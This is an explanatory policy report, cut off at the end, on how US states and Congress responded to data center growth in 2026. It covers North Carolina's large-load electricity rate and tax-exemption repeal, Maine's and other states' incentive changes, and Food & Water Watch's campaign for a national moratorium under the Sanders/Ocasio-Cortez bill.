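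The House passed SB 730 by 69 votes to 44. Senate leader Phil Berger said he was unfamiliar with its details, and the bill was in the Senate rules committee at the end of June, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear powered-data center legislation advances in N.C. House* (2026). HB 1063 went to the House rules committee on April 28. Neither bill appears to have advanced since. The legislature elected in November will have to start again with new bills in 2027.

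### How a large-load rate works

For months, Duke Energy insisted that it needed no special rules for data centers because it could negotiate a confidential contract with each one. In late June, without waiting for a law, it changed its position and proposed a large-load rate to the Utilities Commission, shortly before hearings on an unpopular increase in household rates. The Smart Electric Power Alliance and the North Carolina Clean Energy Technology Center have tracked at least 75 such rates, proposed or approved, in some 35 states, according to Ouzts in *Duke Energy proposes special rules for data centers in North Carolina*.

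Duke's proposal covered customers of 100 MW or more, and those of 50 MW or more that would use at least 80% of their peak demand on average. They would sign contracts for 10 or 15 years and pay for at least 75% of the demand they requested, whether they used it or not. A customer that left early would owe 25% of its remaining bills. Customers would also have to post security, such as cash or a letter of credit, according to Latitude Media's *Duke Energy's light-touch large load tariff could be a problem*.

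Suppose Duke spent $300 million on equipment for the 300 MW campus and needed $35 million a year for 15 years to recover it with 8% interest. If the campus used all the power it requested, it would pay the full $35 million. If demand for AI were lower than expected and the campus used only 100 MW, an ordinary rate based on use would bring in less than $12 million a year, and other customers could have to cover the remaining $23 million. With the 75% minimum, the campus would still pay about $26 million, leaving a shortfall of about $9 million.

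The protection is much weaker if the company leaves. After five years of full payments, Duke would still have about $235 million to recover. The company's minimum bills for the other ten years would total about $263 million, and a quarter of that, $66 million, would go toward the unrecovered amount. Unless Duke found another customer for the equipment, everyone else would have to cover the remaining $169 million or so. Dominion, the largest utility in neighboring Virginia, asks for collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, or $450 million for a campus of this size. That would cover the whole loss if the contract let Dominion draw on it.

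Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Media, called Duke's terms "pretty light-touch" and Dominion's the gold standard. Dominion's minimum payment for lines and substations is 85%, ten points higher than Duke's, but its minimum for power plants is 60%, lower than Duke's. A coalition of nonprofits asked North Carolina for an 85% minimum, 20-year contracts and a 25 MW threshold. In the example above, an 85% minimum would reduce the annual shortfall from about $9 million to $5 million.

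Minimum bills and exit fees protect a utility's other customers only when a data center has signed a contract. Duke now forecasts 8,000 MW of demand from large customers in the Carolinas by 2035, a third more than it forecast a year earlier, and uses that forecast to help justify 9,700 MW of new gas plants. If it builds the plants and the data centers do not come, it will have nobody to charge those fees. This is a realistic danger, given how much PJM's utilities lowered their forecasts within a few months in 2026. The best protection is to hold off on new plants until large customers have signed contracts and posted security, though a utility that waits may lose customers who want power soon.

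The cost of shared transmission is harder to assign, because a substation built for a data center campus clearly serves that campus, while a stronger regional line also serves homes and factories. Duke asked to recover $247 million for grid upgrades from all its customers, arguing that they would all benefit. The Public Staff, the state's official consumer advocate, wanted about $200 million of that charged directly to large customers. Both arguments have some merit, since a new line can make everyone's supply more reliable even if Duke would not have built it without the data centers.

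Zenkin thinks a separate customer class for data centers would make their share of grid upgrade costs easier to trace. Duke proposed adding its new terms to an existing rate for large users, which would keep factories and data centers in the same group. If regulators charged that group for the upgrades, as the Public Staff wanted, a furniture or steel company could be paying for lines built mostly for AI. A separate class would protect factories, but regulators would still have to decide how much of the need for a shared line came from data centers.

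### What North Carolina's regulators approved

In July Duke signed the federal Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Governor Josh Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson replied that Duke should make the same promise to the Utilities Commission. Jackson said it should do so "in writing, where it can be enforced", according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Gov. Stein, AG Jackson Will Hold Duke Energy*. A proposed settlement that month called for faster work on a large-load rate but left its terms open, according to NCLCV's *Duke Energy Reduces Rate Request*. By early October Duke had agreed on a rate with data center operators, but environmental groups said it fell short on some key points, according to Turner's *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff* (2026).

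The commission approved revised terms for large data centers on November 16, in the same orders that raised rates for Duke's other customers. The increases average 3.7% a year over two years at Duke Energy Carolinas and 3.4% at its sister company, Duke Energy Progress, and should begin on January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026). Some of Duke's most vulnerable customers will see larger increases than the rest, according to Turner's *NC regulators approve new rates for data centers in rate hike plan* (2026). A large-load rate limits what future data centers can add to customers' bills but does not undo increases that a utility seeks for other reasons.

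The commission left out a way for technology companies to pay for new clean power. In North Carolina only Duke can sell them electricity, so a company that wants its own solar farm on the grid needs Duke to act as a go-between. Other states have created a "clean transition tariff" for this purpose. Canary Media's *North Carolina utility regulators punt on clean transition tariff* reported that the commission had put off the idea again. Such a tariff would have offered a voluntary alternative to HB 1063's self-supply rule and let companies build solar panels wherever land was cheap.

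Duke Energy Carolinas needed federal approval for its transmission rules for large loads. FERC's June orders did not cover Duke's territory, but in October the commission accepted the utility's own rules despite concerns that costs would shift to other customers. Commissioner David Rosner called them "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections", according to *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns* (Howland, 2026). He also called consumer protections "inadequate across the country" and said FERC might need to do more.

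### South Dakota, Michigan and Illinois

South Dakota also had a moratorium proposal, but it chose rules on costs instead. Cost rules make sense if the main worry is electricity bills, because regulators can tighten a rate after a data center opens. They are less suitable if people are worried about location, such as a site near a school, because changing the rate won't move the building. Cost rules also let construction continue while officials learn how large the costs are, so they work best where the utility demands security before it spends any money.

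A proposal in Michigan would require community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer promises a host community benefits such as money, local jobs or limits on noise. Sheppard Mullin's Marini had recommended these agreements to developers as a voluntary way to win support. A requirement would strengthen a town's position most if the project could not proceed without a signed agreement, because the town would then have an effective veto. If the developer only had to negotiate, a determined company could wait until the town gave in.

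These agreements help the community that hosts a campus, while cost rules protect the utility's other customers, so a state would need the two together to protect both groups. At the $1 million per megawatt that New York's development agency has suggested, a 300 MW campus would pay its host community $300 million. A household in another county served by the same utility would get none of that money, and could still have to help pay the $169 million in costs left behind if the campus closed early. A large-load rate protects that household but does not compensate the campus's neighbors for noise.

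Even rules that let construction continue can be hard to pass. On September 30 the US Senate blocked a federal bill also called the Ratepayer Protection Act. It would have required state regulators only to consider whether large users should bear the added cost of power infrastructure, according to KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*. National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026) reported that Democrats dismissed it as little more than political messaging. In Illinois, talks on a broader bill covering data centers' water use, energy use and effect on utility bills had stalled by early December. Supporters have one last chance to pass it, in the legislature's lame-duck session in January, according to Gopal's *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (2026).

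## Ending tax breaks for data centers

Most states exempt data centers from some of the taxes that other businesses pay. A state can end those breaks without stopping construction, because a site that loses them keeps its permits, zoning and place in the queue for power. In 2026, Maine excluded new data centers from two of its incentive programs, North Carolina ended one exemption and kept the rest, and the governors of New York and Maryland called for repeals.

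### How the breaks work

States usually exempt data centers from sales tax and from use tax, the equivalent tax on goods bought elsewhere. Until July 2026, North Carolina exempted data centers' electricity and equipment, including servers, software, chillers, and substations. To qualify, a site needed $75 million of private investment within five years, wages that met a county standard, and health insurance for full-time staff, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Sales & Use Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026). North Carolina set no minimum number of new jobs, while Virginia requires 50 and Illinois requires 20.

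Local governments can add a property tax abatement, which reduces or waives the yearly tax on a site's buildings or equipment. Companies owe sales tax only when they buy something, but an exemption on servers can save them money repeatedly because servers wear out or become obsolete and need replacing. The department assumes that companies replace computing equipment every 5.5 years, power equipment every 10 and cooling systems every 20.

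North Carolina now taxes data center electricity at 7%, and the department's estimates imply about the same rate on equipment. At that rate, the exemption saves a company $70 million on $1 billion of servers. The company would buy four sets in its first 20 years, so it would save $280 million if prices stayed the same.

The electricity exemption involves less money. The department estimates that a 50 MW site running at 75% of its capacity would pay Duke Energy about $20 million a year, so a 100 MW site would pay about $40 million. The tax on $40 million of electricity is $2.8 million a year, or $56 million over 20 years. If the same site used both the servers and the electricity, ending only the electricity exemption would recover a sixth of the total.

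The department's statewide estimates cover the roughly 800 MW of data centers operating in December 2025 and another 6,300 MW that companies had proposed or begun to build.

| Exemption in North Carolina | Existing sites | If companies build all 6,300 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $20 million a year | $160 million a year |
| Replacement equipment | $25–37 million a year | $205–308 million a year |
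| First set of equipment | Not estimated | $1.5–2.3 billion in total |

The last column totals $365 million to $468 million a year once the sites are running. A companion memo, the North Carolina Office of the Governor's *Sales & Use Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026), gives "around $450 million", near the top of that range.

These figures are rough because companies do not have to tell the state how much tax they avoid. Inside Climate News asked Microsoft and Google for their totals. Microsoft pointed to a web page about its investments, and Google did not reply. The department assumed that every data center in the state qualifies, which may make its estimate of the current cost too high. It also assumed that equipment costs $3.5 million to $5.3 million per megawatt. Servers with AI chips cost far more, so the estimate for future sites could be much too low.

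Earlier forecasts were too low. In 2015, North Carolina legislative staff expected the exemption to cost $4 million a year, less than a tenth of the current estimate. Ohio projected in 2024 that its exemption would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, but the state reported nearly $1.6 billion for 2025, according to Fortune (2026). *Data center tax break created to boost economy, add jobs in Pa* (Huangpu and Caruso, 2026) reported that Pennsylvania budget officials expect the state to lose about $2 billion by mid-2031.

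### North Carolina's dispute

Governor Josh Stein, a Democrat, took the two memos to his energy task force in April and asked it to consider changing or ending the exemptions. He said that with trillions of dollars flowing into data centers, "they simply do not need economic incentives to occur" (WHQR, *Gov. Stein asks energy task force to consider overhaul or elimination*, 2026). Amazon's representative, Rob Corradi, replied that companies had committed billions of dollars to the state on the understanding that the tax rules would last.

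Some Republicans wanted to go further than Stein later proposed. On April 30, two Republicans and a Democrat introduced HB 1213. It would have repealed the exemptions for software, electricity and equipment, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for H 1213 (2025-2026)* (2026). HB 1063, the bill on power and water, also had a clause ending data center incentives. House Speaker Destin Hall said data centers should pay the same tax as the business next door. Senate leader Phil Berger was willing to review the exemptions, but in May the two leaders agreed to end only the electricity exemption.

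In June, Stein's office was discussing a fuller plan with lawmakers. Public Radio East's *Gov. Stein proposes phasing out North Carolina's tax incentives for data centers* (2026) lists its four parts:

- The electricity exemption would end at the close of 2026.
- Companies would have until the same date to apply for the other exemptions.
- Those that applied in 2026 would have to invest their $75 million by the end of 2028.
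- All the remaining sales tax exemptions would end at the close of 2032.

Under Stein's plan, a company that applied in time and opened a data center in 2029 with $1 billion of servers would have saved $70 million in tax on them. It would then have paid $70 million in tax when it replaced them in 2034. A company that applied in 2027 would have paid tax on both sets.

The Data Center Coalition said the plan "sends a signal that North Carolina is closed for business" (Skibell, 2026, *Data centers push back on North Carolina's tax plan*). Its state policy director, Khara Boender, added that the talks were already making developers unsure whether they could build in the state. That may be true of a company choosing a site in 2026, since the application deadline was only six months away. The 2032 end date is weaker evidence for the coalition's claim, because Georgia's and South Carolina's exemptions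 are due to expire the same year and Virginia's in 2035. North Carolina is currently one of about six states whose exemption has no end date.

Lawmakers kept to the leaders' narrower deal. The state budget, which Stein signed on July 7, ended the electricity exemption but left "at least two others" in place, according to Skibell's *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax* (2026). EY's *North Carolina repeals sales and use tax exemption for electricity* (2026) confirms that equipment remains exempt. The budget therefore sets no deadline for new applications and no end date for the exemption on servers.

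But the legislature moved faster on electricity than Stein had asked. The tax applies from the first billing period that starts on or after August 6, 2026, according to the North Carolina Department of Revenue's *Important Notice* (2026). It covers both existing and new data centers. Companies must also report each quarter how much tax they paid on electricity, with the first report due on October 30. Since the rate is 7%, the state can use these reports to calculate what each company spends on power. It still has no comparable record of spending on servers, which have the larger exemption.

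*NC budget scales back data center tax break* (Pomeranz, 2026) reports that the legislature's analysts expect the change to bring the state's General Fund $21.4 million in the 2026–27 fiscal year and $28.6 million by 2030–31, an increase of about a third. If companies built all 6,300 MW, the tax on their electricity would be eight times what existing sites owe. The analysts therefore seem to expect few of the proposed sites to be running by 2031, a much more cautious view than the one behind the $450 million figure.

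Stein said at the signing that "you and I will no longer be subsidizing their energy consumption". That is right about the tax, but any subsidy within electricity rates is a separate matter, which the Utilities Commission took up in November. Money in the General Fund does not reduce anyone's power bill.

### Maine's law and the plans in New York and Maryland

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, signed LD 713 on April 23, the day before she vetoed the statewide moratorium. The law excludes data centers from two programs, according to the Maine Senate's *Sen. Grohoski champions new Maine law excluding data centers* (2026). One is the Business Equipment Tax Exemption, which removes all property tax from eligible equipment. The other is the Dirigo Business Incentives Program, which offers income tax credits for investment.

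The equipment exemption was a bad deal for a host town because the state repays only half of the property tax the town loses. A town with a 1.5% tax rate and a data center with $100 million of equipment would give up $1.5 million a year and get $750,000 back, while still paying for roads and fire protection. The bill's sponsor, Senator Nicole Grohoski, argued that lawmakers had designed both programs for businesses that create lasting, well-paid jobs, and she asked the tax committee whether data centers "fit that profile" (Vermont Public, 2026).

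The law applies to data centers that begin operating on or after August 1, 2026, so existing sites keep any tax breaks they have, though no data center was in the Dirigo program, according to Grohoski's testimony. A fiscal note from the Maine Legislature (2026) says that the state could gain revenue but that nobody can yet estimate how much. Lawmakers also ordered a study of other incentives, such as tax increment financing, in which a town sets aside the extra property tax from a project and can return some of it to the developer.

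Mills's two decisions show the difference between ending a subsidy and stopping construction. The moratorium would have blocked the data center at the old mill in Jay. Under LD 713, the developers can build it but will pay property tax on servers that the old rules would have exempted.

A week after halting state permits for large data centers, New York Governor Kathy Hochul said she would push a bill in 2027 to end their state and local tax incentives, including those that developers negotiate with local development agencies. "There should not be any tax breaks," she said (French, 2026, *Hochul goes after tax incentives for data centers*). The permit pause is temporary, but a repeal would apply to every large data center that New York approves afterward.

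On September 23, Maryland Governor Wes Moore signed an executive order on data center development and called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption (Office of Governor Wes Moore, *Governor Moore Signs Executive Order Codifying Responsible Data Center Development Framework*, 2026). He stopped short of a pause or ban (Willis and Wintrode, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*, 2026).

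Seven months earlier, Moore's own administration had raised concerns about a repeal bill, HB 560. The Maryland Department of Commerce (2026) warned that companies with half-built projects would suddenly pay 6% more for their hardware, after the state had promised some of them an exemption for up to 20 years. This is a good argument against immediate repeal, but a much weaker one against a repeal that spares existing projects or gives them several years' notice, as Stein's plan would have done.

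Other states have chosen to change different parts of the tax bill. Grant Thornton's *North Carolina and Virginia address taxation of data centers* (2026) describes several of them.

| State | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | New data centers lose the equipment exemption and Dirigo credits | Law, for sites opening from August 2026 |
| Maryland | End of the sales tax exemption | Governor's proposal |
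| Minnesota | End of the electricity exemption, plus fees based on peak demand | Laws passed in 2025 |
| New York | End of state and local breaks for large sites | Governor's plan for 2027 |
| North Carolina | End of the electricity exemption | Law, from August 2026 |
| Virginia | New tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour; sales tax exemption stays | Law, July 2026 to June 2028 |
| Washington State | End of the exemption for replacement equipment | Law, from July 2026 |

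Washington's change addresses the recurring cost by taxing companies each time they replace their servers. Virginia kept its exemption but may still collect more from each site than North Carolina does on electricity. A 100 MW data center running at 75% of capacity would owe about $7.2 million a year under Virginia's new tax, compared with $2.8 million in North Carolina. Virginia expects to raise $1.2 billion over two years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). The state Senate had wanted to end the exemption in 2027 but gave that up in the compromise.

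A few states have offered new tax breaks with conditions. In 2025 Kansas created a 20-year exemption for investments above $250 million that meet water and sustainability requirements, and Michigan extended credits to data centers that get 90% of their electricity from renewable sources. Stein's office considered similar conditions, such as limiting the exemption to companies that accept a large-load rate or supply their own power. A state that repeals its exemption outright can no longer use it to get companies to accept such conditions.

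### Whether the exemptions pay for themselves

A tax exemption gains a state nothing if the company would have built there anyway. According to the North Carolina governor's memo, a report commissioned by Georgia's state auditors found that developers would have built 70% of Georgia's data centers without an exemption. The memo also says that almost all data center companies rank "speed to power" (how soon a site can get electricity) above taxes. Greg LeRoy, who directs Good Jobs First, a research group that has long criticized such subsidies, also told Maryland legislators that the companies do not need the money (*Testimony of Greg LeRoy*, 2026).

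The companies' ranking makes financial sense. If $1 billion of servers lasts 5.5 years, each year of use is worth about $180 million, more than twice the $70 million in sales tax. A company should therefore accept the tax to open a year sooner. But if two states can supply power equally soon, the tax could easily determine which one a company chooses. Business groups and labor unions made this argument in Ohio, warning that pausing the tax break could send investment to other states.

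Georgia's finding also implies that 30% of data centers did depend on the exemption. The North Carolina governor's figure of $450 million a year holds only if no developer leaves. If the state repealed all its exemptions and lost 30% of the proposed capacity, it would still collect roughly $255 million to $330 million a year from the new sites, but it would lose the other taxes that the unbuilt sites would have paid.

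The cost per job looks high under almost any assumptions. For a data center with $1 billion of servers and 100 permanent workers, about as many as Mills expected in Jay, exempting the first set of servers would cost North Carolina $700,000 per job. If only three in ten such data centers came because of the exemption, the state would spend $2.3 million for each job the exemption attracted, not counting replacement servers. These figures exclude construction jobs, which often outnumber the permanent ones but last only a few years.

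The industry counts jobs much more broadly. A PwC report for the Data Center Coalition credited the industry with supporting 87,380 jobs in North Carolina in 2023 and $939 million in state and local taxes. The state has about 800 MW of data centers, so that is roughly 109 jobs per megawatt, or almost 33,000 for a 300 MW campus. No data center employs that many people, so most of these jobs must be elsewhere in the economy. The tax figure is nearly 20 times the estimated cost of the exemptions, but if Georgia's finding applies in North Carolina, most of that revenue would probably continue without the exemptions.

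A proper audit would require data on how much tax each company avoided and how many people it hired. Virginia, Georgia and Illinois collect both every year. North Carolina asks only for the planned investment, before construction. Maryland's exemption, which lawmakers have been arguing over, requires only five jobs, and neither the Department of Commerce nor the Comptroller knows what it costs, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Sales and Use Tax and Property Tax* (2026).

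Counties have their own reasons to defend tax breaks. A county that wins a data center collects property tax from it, while the state bears much of the cost of a sales tax exemption. Maryland's counties opposed HB 560 partly because it would have ended their power to waive tax on data center equipment. Conduit Street (2026), the blog of the state's association of counties, called that power "an important policy tool".

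Counties' power to offer tax breaks can leave them worse off as a group. If two counties compete for a site that would owe $10 million a year in taxes, and the winner waives half, the company saves $5 million a year and the state gains no extra investment. North Carolina's SB 730 would have prevented this by barring all local incentives for data centers. Arp, its co-author, also defended the ban because one county's incentive can raise electricity rates for people far outside it. The bill stalled, so North Carolina's counties can still bid against each other.

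## Food and Water Watch and the case for a national moratorium

State pauses, cost rules and tax repeals leave developers free to build elsewhere. Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group, wants Congress to remove that option by halting new data centers nationwide. Few others held this position when the group began its campaign in October 2025. By the summer of 2026, more than 500 organizations had joined and a bill had been introduced in both houses, though it is based on a rather different argument from the group's.

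### From one group to a coalition

On October 23, 2025, Food & Water Watch called for a halt to the approval and construction of large data centers. *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025) described the group as "likely the first" national organization to ask for this, though by March 2026 the group had dropped the word "likely". Its executive director, Wenonah Hauter, wanted time to "properly examine all manner of potential harm before it's too late".

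On December 8, 2025, more than 230 organizations demanded a national moratorium on data centers in a letter to Congress, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025). The signers range from Greenpeace to an acupuncture practice in Florida, so their number is a better measure of Food & Water Watch's reach than of expertise on power grids. About 50 are from New York, where the legislature passed a statewide moratorium six months later.

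The group published a longer case, *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers*, on March 4, 2026. The same day, seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, which Hauter dismissed as "hollow platitudes". According to Food & Water Watch's *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026), the report covers power, water and fossil fuels, but also farmland, noise, children, democracy and the risk of "national economic catastrophe", which no set of rules for data centers could settle in full.

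A second letter, with more than 520 signers, followed on June 11, along with a new coalition to share resources among local, state and national campaigns. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes the June letter as opposing new hyperscale data centers, whereas the December letter opposed all new data centers. The group's announcements give no threshold in megawatts, so it is unclear whether a 15 MW site would count as hyperscale.

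In November the group also fought a federal permitting bill. *160+ Groups to Congress* (Gladstone, 2026) announced a letter opposing both the bill and AI data centers on public land. Congress passed the bill anyway, and President Trump signed it on December 3.

### What the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate on March 25. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced an identical House bill on June 24, according to WilmerHale. Food & Water Watch asks supporters to back the legislation in an online petition, *Congress*.

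The bill covers any site, however little power it uses, that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also covers sites above 20 MW that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or that cool their hardware with liquid, even if nobody uses them for AI. It would therefore cover a 25 MW liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting, since it has no exemption for research, medicine or defense, but not a 60 MW data storage site with air-cooled, low-power racks.

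The bill's title mentions only "new data centers", but its text says neither construction nor "upgrading" could "commence or proceed" at new or existing sites. Work would therefore stop on half-built campuses, which New York's act would exempt. The ban on upgrading could matter even more. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, describes a freeze on expanding existing sites, but the bill counts server racks as part of a data center and doesn't define an upgrade. Replacing a dead server with the same model is probably a repair, while replacing old chips with faster ones looks like an upgrade. If companies replace computing equipment every 5.5 years, as North Carolina's commerce department assumes, a five-year freeze could leave existing AI sites running on machines near the end of their lives.

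The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them;
- new data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- affected communities can approve or reject each project;
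- data centers get no government subsidy and create union jobs with strong labor standards.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so the freeze would continue if Congress met every other condition but omitted that provision. A later Congress could still repeal the moratorium without meeting the conditions, because no Congress can bind the next. The bill's main effect would be that construction, which now continues by default, would stay frozen unless Congress acted.

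Sanders's case is mainly about AI itself. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". Its opening findings quote executives and scientists on job losses, surveillance and human extinction, and only one finding, about a site in Louisiana, mentions electricity use. The bill would block construction until the government began approving AI products, even if every new data center paid its full costs, ran on clean power and used no water. Food & Water Watch is therefore backing a freeze that could continue after its own main complaints were resolved.

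### The bill's prospects

In March, the Associated Press called the bill unlikely to advance (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). The House version had nine cosponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it. In late August, the Senate version still had no sponsor besides Sanders and had not left committee (LegiScan, *US SB4214*, 2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. At a Food & Water Watch press conference on November 17, current and newly elected House Democrats called for the moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the House floor. Frank Pallone, who may chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee next, endorsed a national moratorium in June, Siegel (2026) reported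 in *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*. The committee's current chairman, Brett Guthrie, remains firmly opposed, Patteson and Merino (2026) wrote in *Daily on Energy*. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a prominent Republican, supports the idea, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

The moratorium bill has very little chance of becoming law before 2029. It expires with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. A September bill that would only have required state regulators to consider charging large users got 57, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026), and Democrats blocked it because they considered it too weak. Trump, who called data centers "LIQUID GOLD", would almost certainly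 veto a moratorium, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The moratorium may be more useful to Democrats as a threat than as a law. Siegel (2026) reported in *Pallone plots data center crackdown* that Pallone wanted either guardrails on the industry or a halt to construction, a choice that gives companies a reason to negotiate. Democrats could also try to restrict data centers through a spending bill. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine, who also spoke on November 17, is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department, and she could try to bar the department from leasing public land for data centers.

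### Whether data centers raise household bills

Food & Water Watch's argument, put together from its letters and statements, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Data centers raise household electricity bills.
2. Their use of water and energy does serious harm.
3. Present rules cannot prevent this.
4. Building should therefore stop until adequate rules exist.

The December letter's argument about electricity bills relies on a weak statistic. Its signers wrote that electricity rates rose 21.3% from 2021 to 2024, "drastically outpacing inflation", and that data centers were largely responsible. But consumer prices rose about 16% over the same period, so the real increase was only about 5%. Data centers were probably not the main cause. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew faster between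 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases.

That result makes sense because much of a utility's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so the price of each megawatt-hour includes $100 of fixed cost. A 300 MW campus running at 80% of capacity would buy another 2.1 million megawatt-hours a year. If the utility can serve it with existing equipment and charges everyone the same average rate, the fixed cost every customer pays falls to about $83 per megawatt-hour.

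If the campus needs new plants and lines costing $300 million a year, the figure rises to about $107 and everyone pays more. The break-even point is $210 million a year. Large loads can therefore lower bills while a utility has spare capacity and raise them once that capacity runs out.

In PJM, capacity did run short. The region's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the cost of the 2025–26 capacity auction to existing and forecast data center demand. Customers began paying those prices in June 2025, after the period covered by the letter's statistic. The group's case would be much stronger if it relied on PJM's auctions instead of national rates from 2021 to 2024.

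Some recent cases favor the industry. In a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion article, *Data center bans don't protect communities. They paralyze them*, Robert Mayo of North Dakota State University describes one in Ellendale, North Dakota. Applied Digital bought "stranded" wind power there, which by Mayo's account reduced local electricity rates by $5 million in one year. Power is stranded when full transmission lines keep it from reaching distant customers, so the data center used energy that might have gone to waste. Most sites in PJM do not have this advantage.

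North Carolina's situation is closer to PJM's. Duke Energy expects data centers and other large users to account for more than 80% of the new demand it must meet (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). Household bills there will depend heavily on how well the state's new large-load rate works.

### Water and energy use

Food & Water Watch's best-known figure is that AI data centers could use 720 billion gallons of water a year by 2028 "simply to cool the facilities", enough for the indoor needs of 18.5 million households. That figure is too high for cooling alone. The group expects the same data centers to use 300 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so evaporating about 120 billion gallons could remove all of it. Cooling towers also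 discharge some water to flush out minerals, but far less than the remaining 600 billion gallons.

The group may have included the water that power plants use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centers had consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity had consumed another 211 billion. Tripling the total gives about 680 billion gallons, close to the group's number. This water use still affects supplies, but generating the electricity with solar panels and wind turbines would eliminate most of it, while changing the data centers' cooling systems would not. The 17 billion gallons used directly would meet the indoor needs of about 440,000 households at the group's rate per household.

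Those are also estimates, because companies seldom publish meter readings for each site. The local effect can be large. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, according to city records that The Oregonian obtained only after a legal fight over whether they were a trade secret. A national average would have been little help in deciding whether The Dalles could supply another data center.

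The Sanders bill would require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, including its water and energy use, and would let the department issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check the reports. Congress could pass these requirements and powers without stopping any construction.

The group's electricity forecast is more believable. At 300 terawatt-hours, data centers would use about 7% of the country's electricity in 2028, which is between the 4.7% they used in 2024 and the Energy Department's range for 2030.

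The December letter also states that fossil fuels supply 56% of data centers' power. That is slightly less than fossil fuels' share of all US power generation, which was about 60% in 2023. What utilities build next matters more for the climate, so Duke's planned gas plants are better evidence for the group's case than the 56% figure.

### Whether present rules can prevent the harm

Food & Water Watch's petition wrongly describes data center projects as "completely unregulated". Mayo cites the federal Clean Air Act, NEPA and the Endangered Species Act, and counts at least 18 states with special rate classes for large users. He also treats the Ratepayer Protection Pledge as a guarantee, though it isn't binding until its terms are written into a contract or tariff.

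The group could more carefully claim that the rules have gaps. Federal reviews and permits do not cover many private sites or the water they buy, large-load rates only partly protect other customers, and no town can limit the combined demand on its grid.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the permitting law that Trump signed on December 3, requires data centers to pay for their own grid connections, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, one of its four sponsors, said it would "end data center free-loading". Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that developers must also provide the power for their sites. If he is right, the law could ease the shortage behind PJM's prices, but if it covers only connections and grid upgrades, data centers could still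 push those prices up.

Geman (2026) reported in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* that the same law also limits lawsuits over permits and the scope and length of reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act, which widens a gap in environmental oversight. Since December, the group's premise has therefore become weaker on household bills but stronger on the environment. Geman expects new lobbying over what data centers must pay, so the progress on bills is not yet secure.

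Gaps in the rules alone do not justify stopping construction everywhere. Mayo contrasts Ellendale with Williston, another North Dakota town, where Atlas Power built 800 feet from homes and overwhelmed the local grid until the county commission voted to cut its power. A national moratorium would have stopped both projects. Supporters could answer that Williston's residents got relief only after the damage was done, and that a pause is meant to prevent such damage.

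A pause can also be much narrower. The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center connections until July 2025, when state regulators approved a special rate for data centers. The pause applied only where the grid was under strain.

The best argument for acting nationally is that developers can move projects to another state. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affected the same air and water. The institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls this a collective action problem. A state that adopts strict rules may lose the tax revenue and keep much of the pollution. National minimum standards would also solve this problem, and a freeze would be needed only if Congress expected the standards to take years.

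### China, jobs and building abroad

Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, opposed the Sanders bill, saying, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." The United States has 54% of the world's hyperscale data centers, according to Mayo, who argues that every month of delay pushes investment toward China, Europe and the Middle East.

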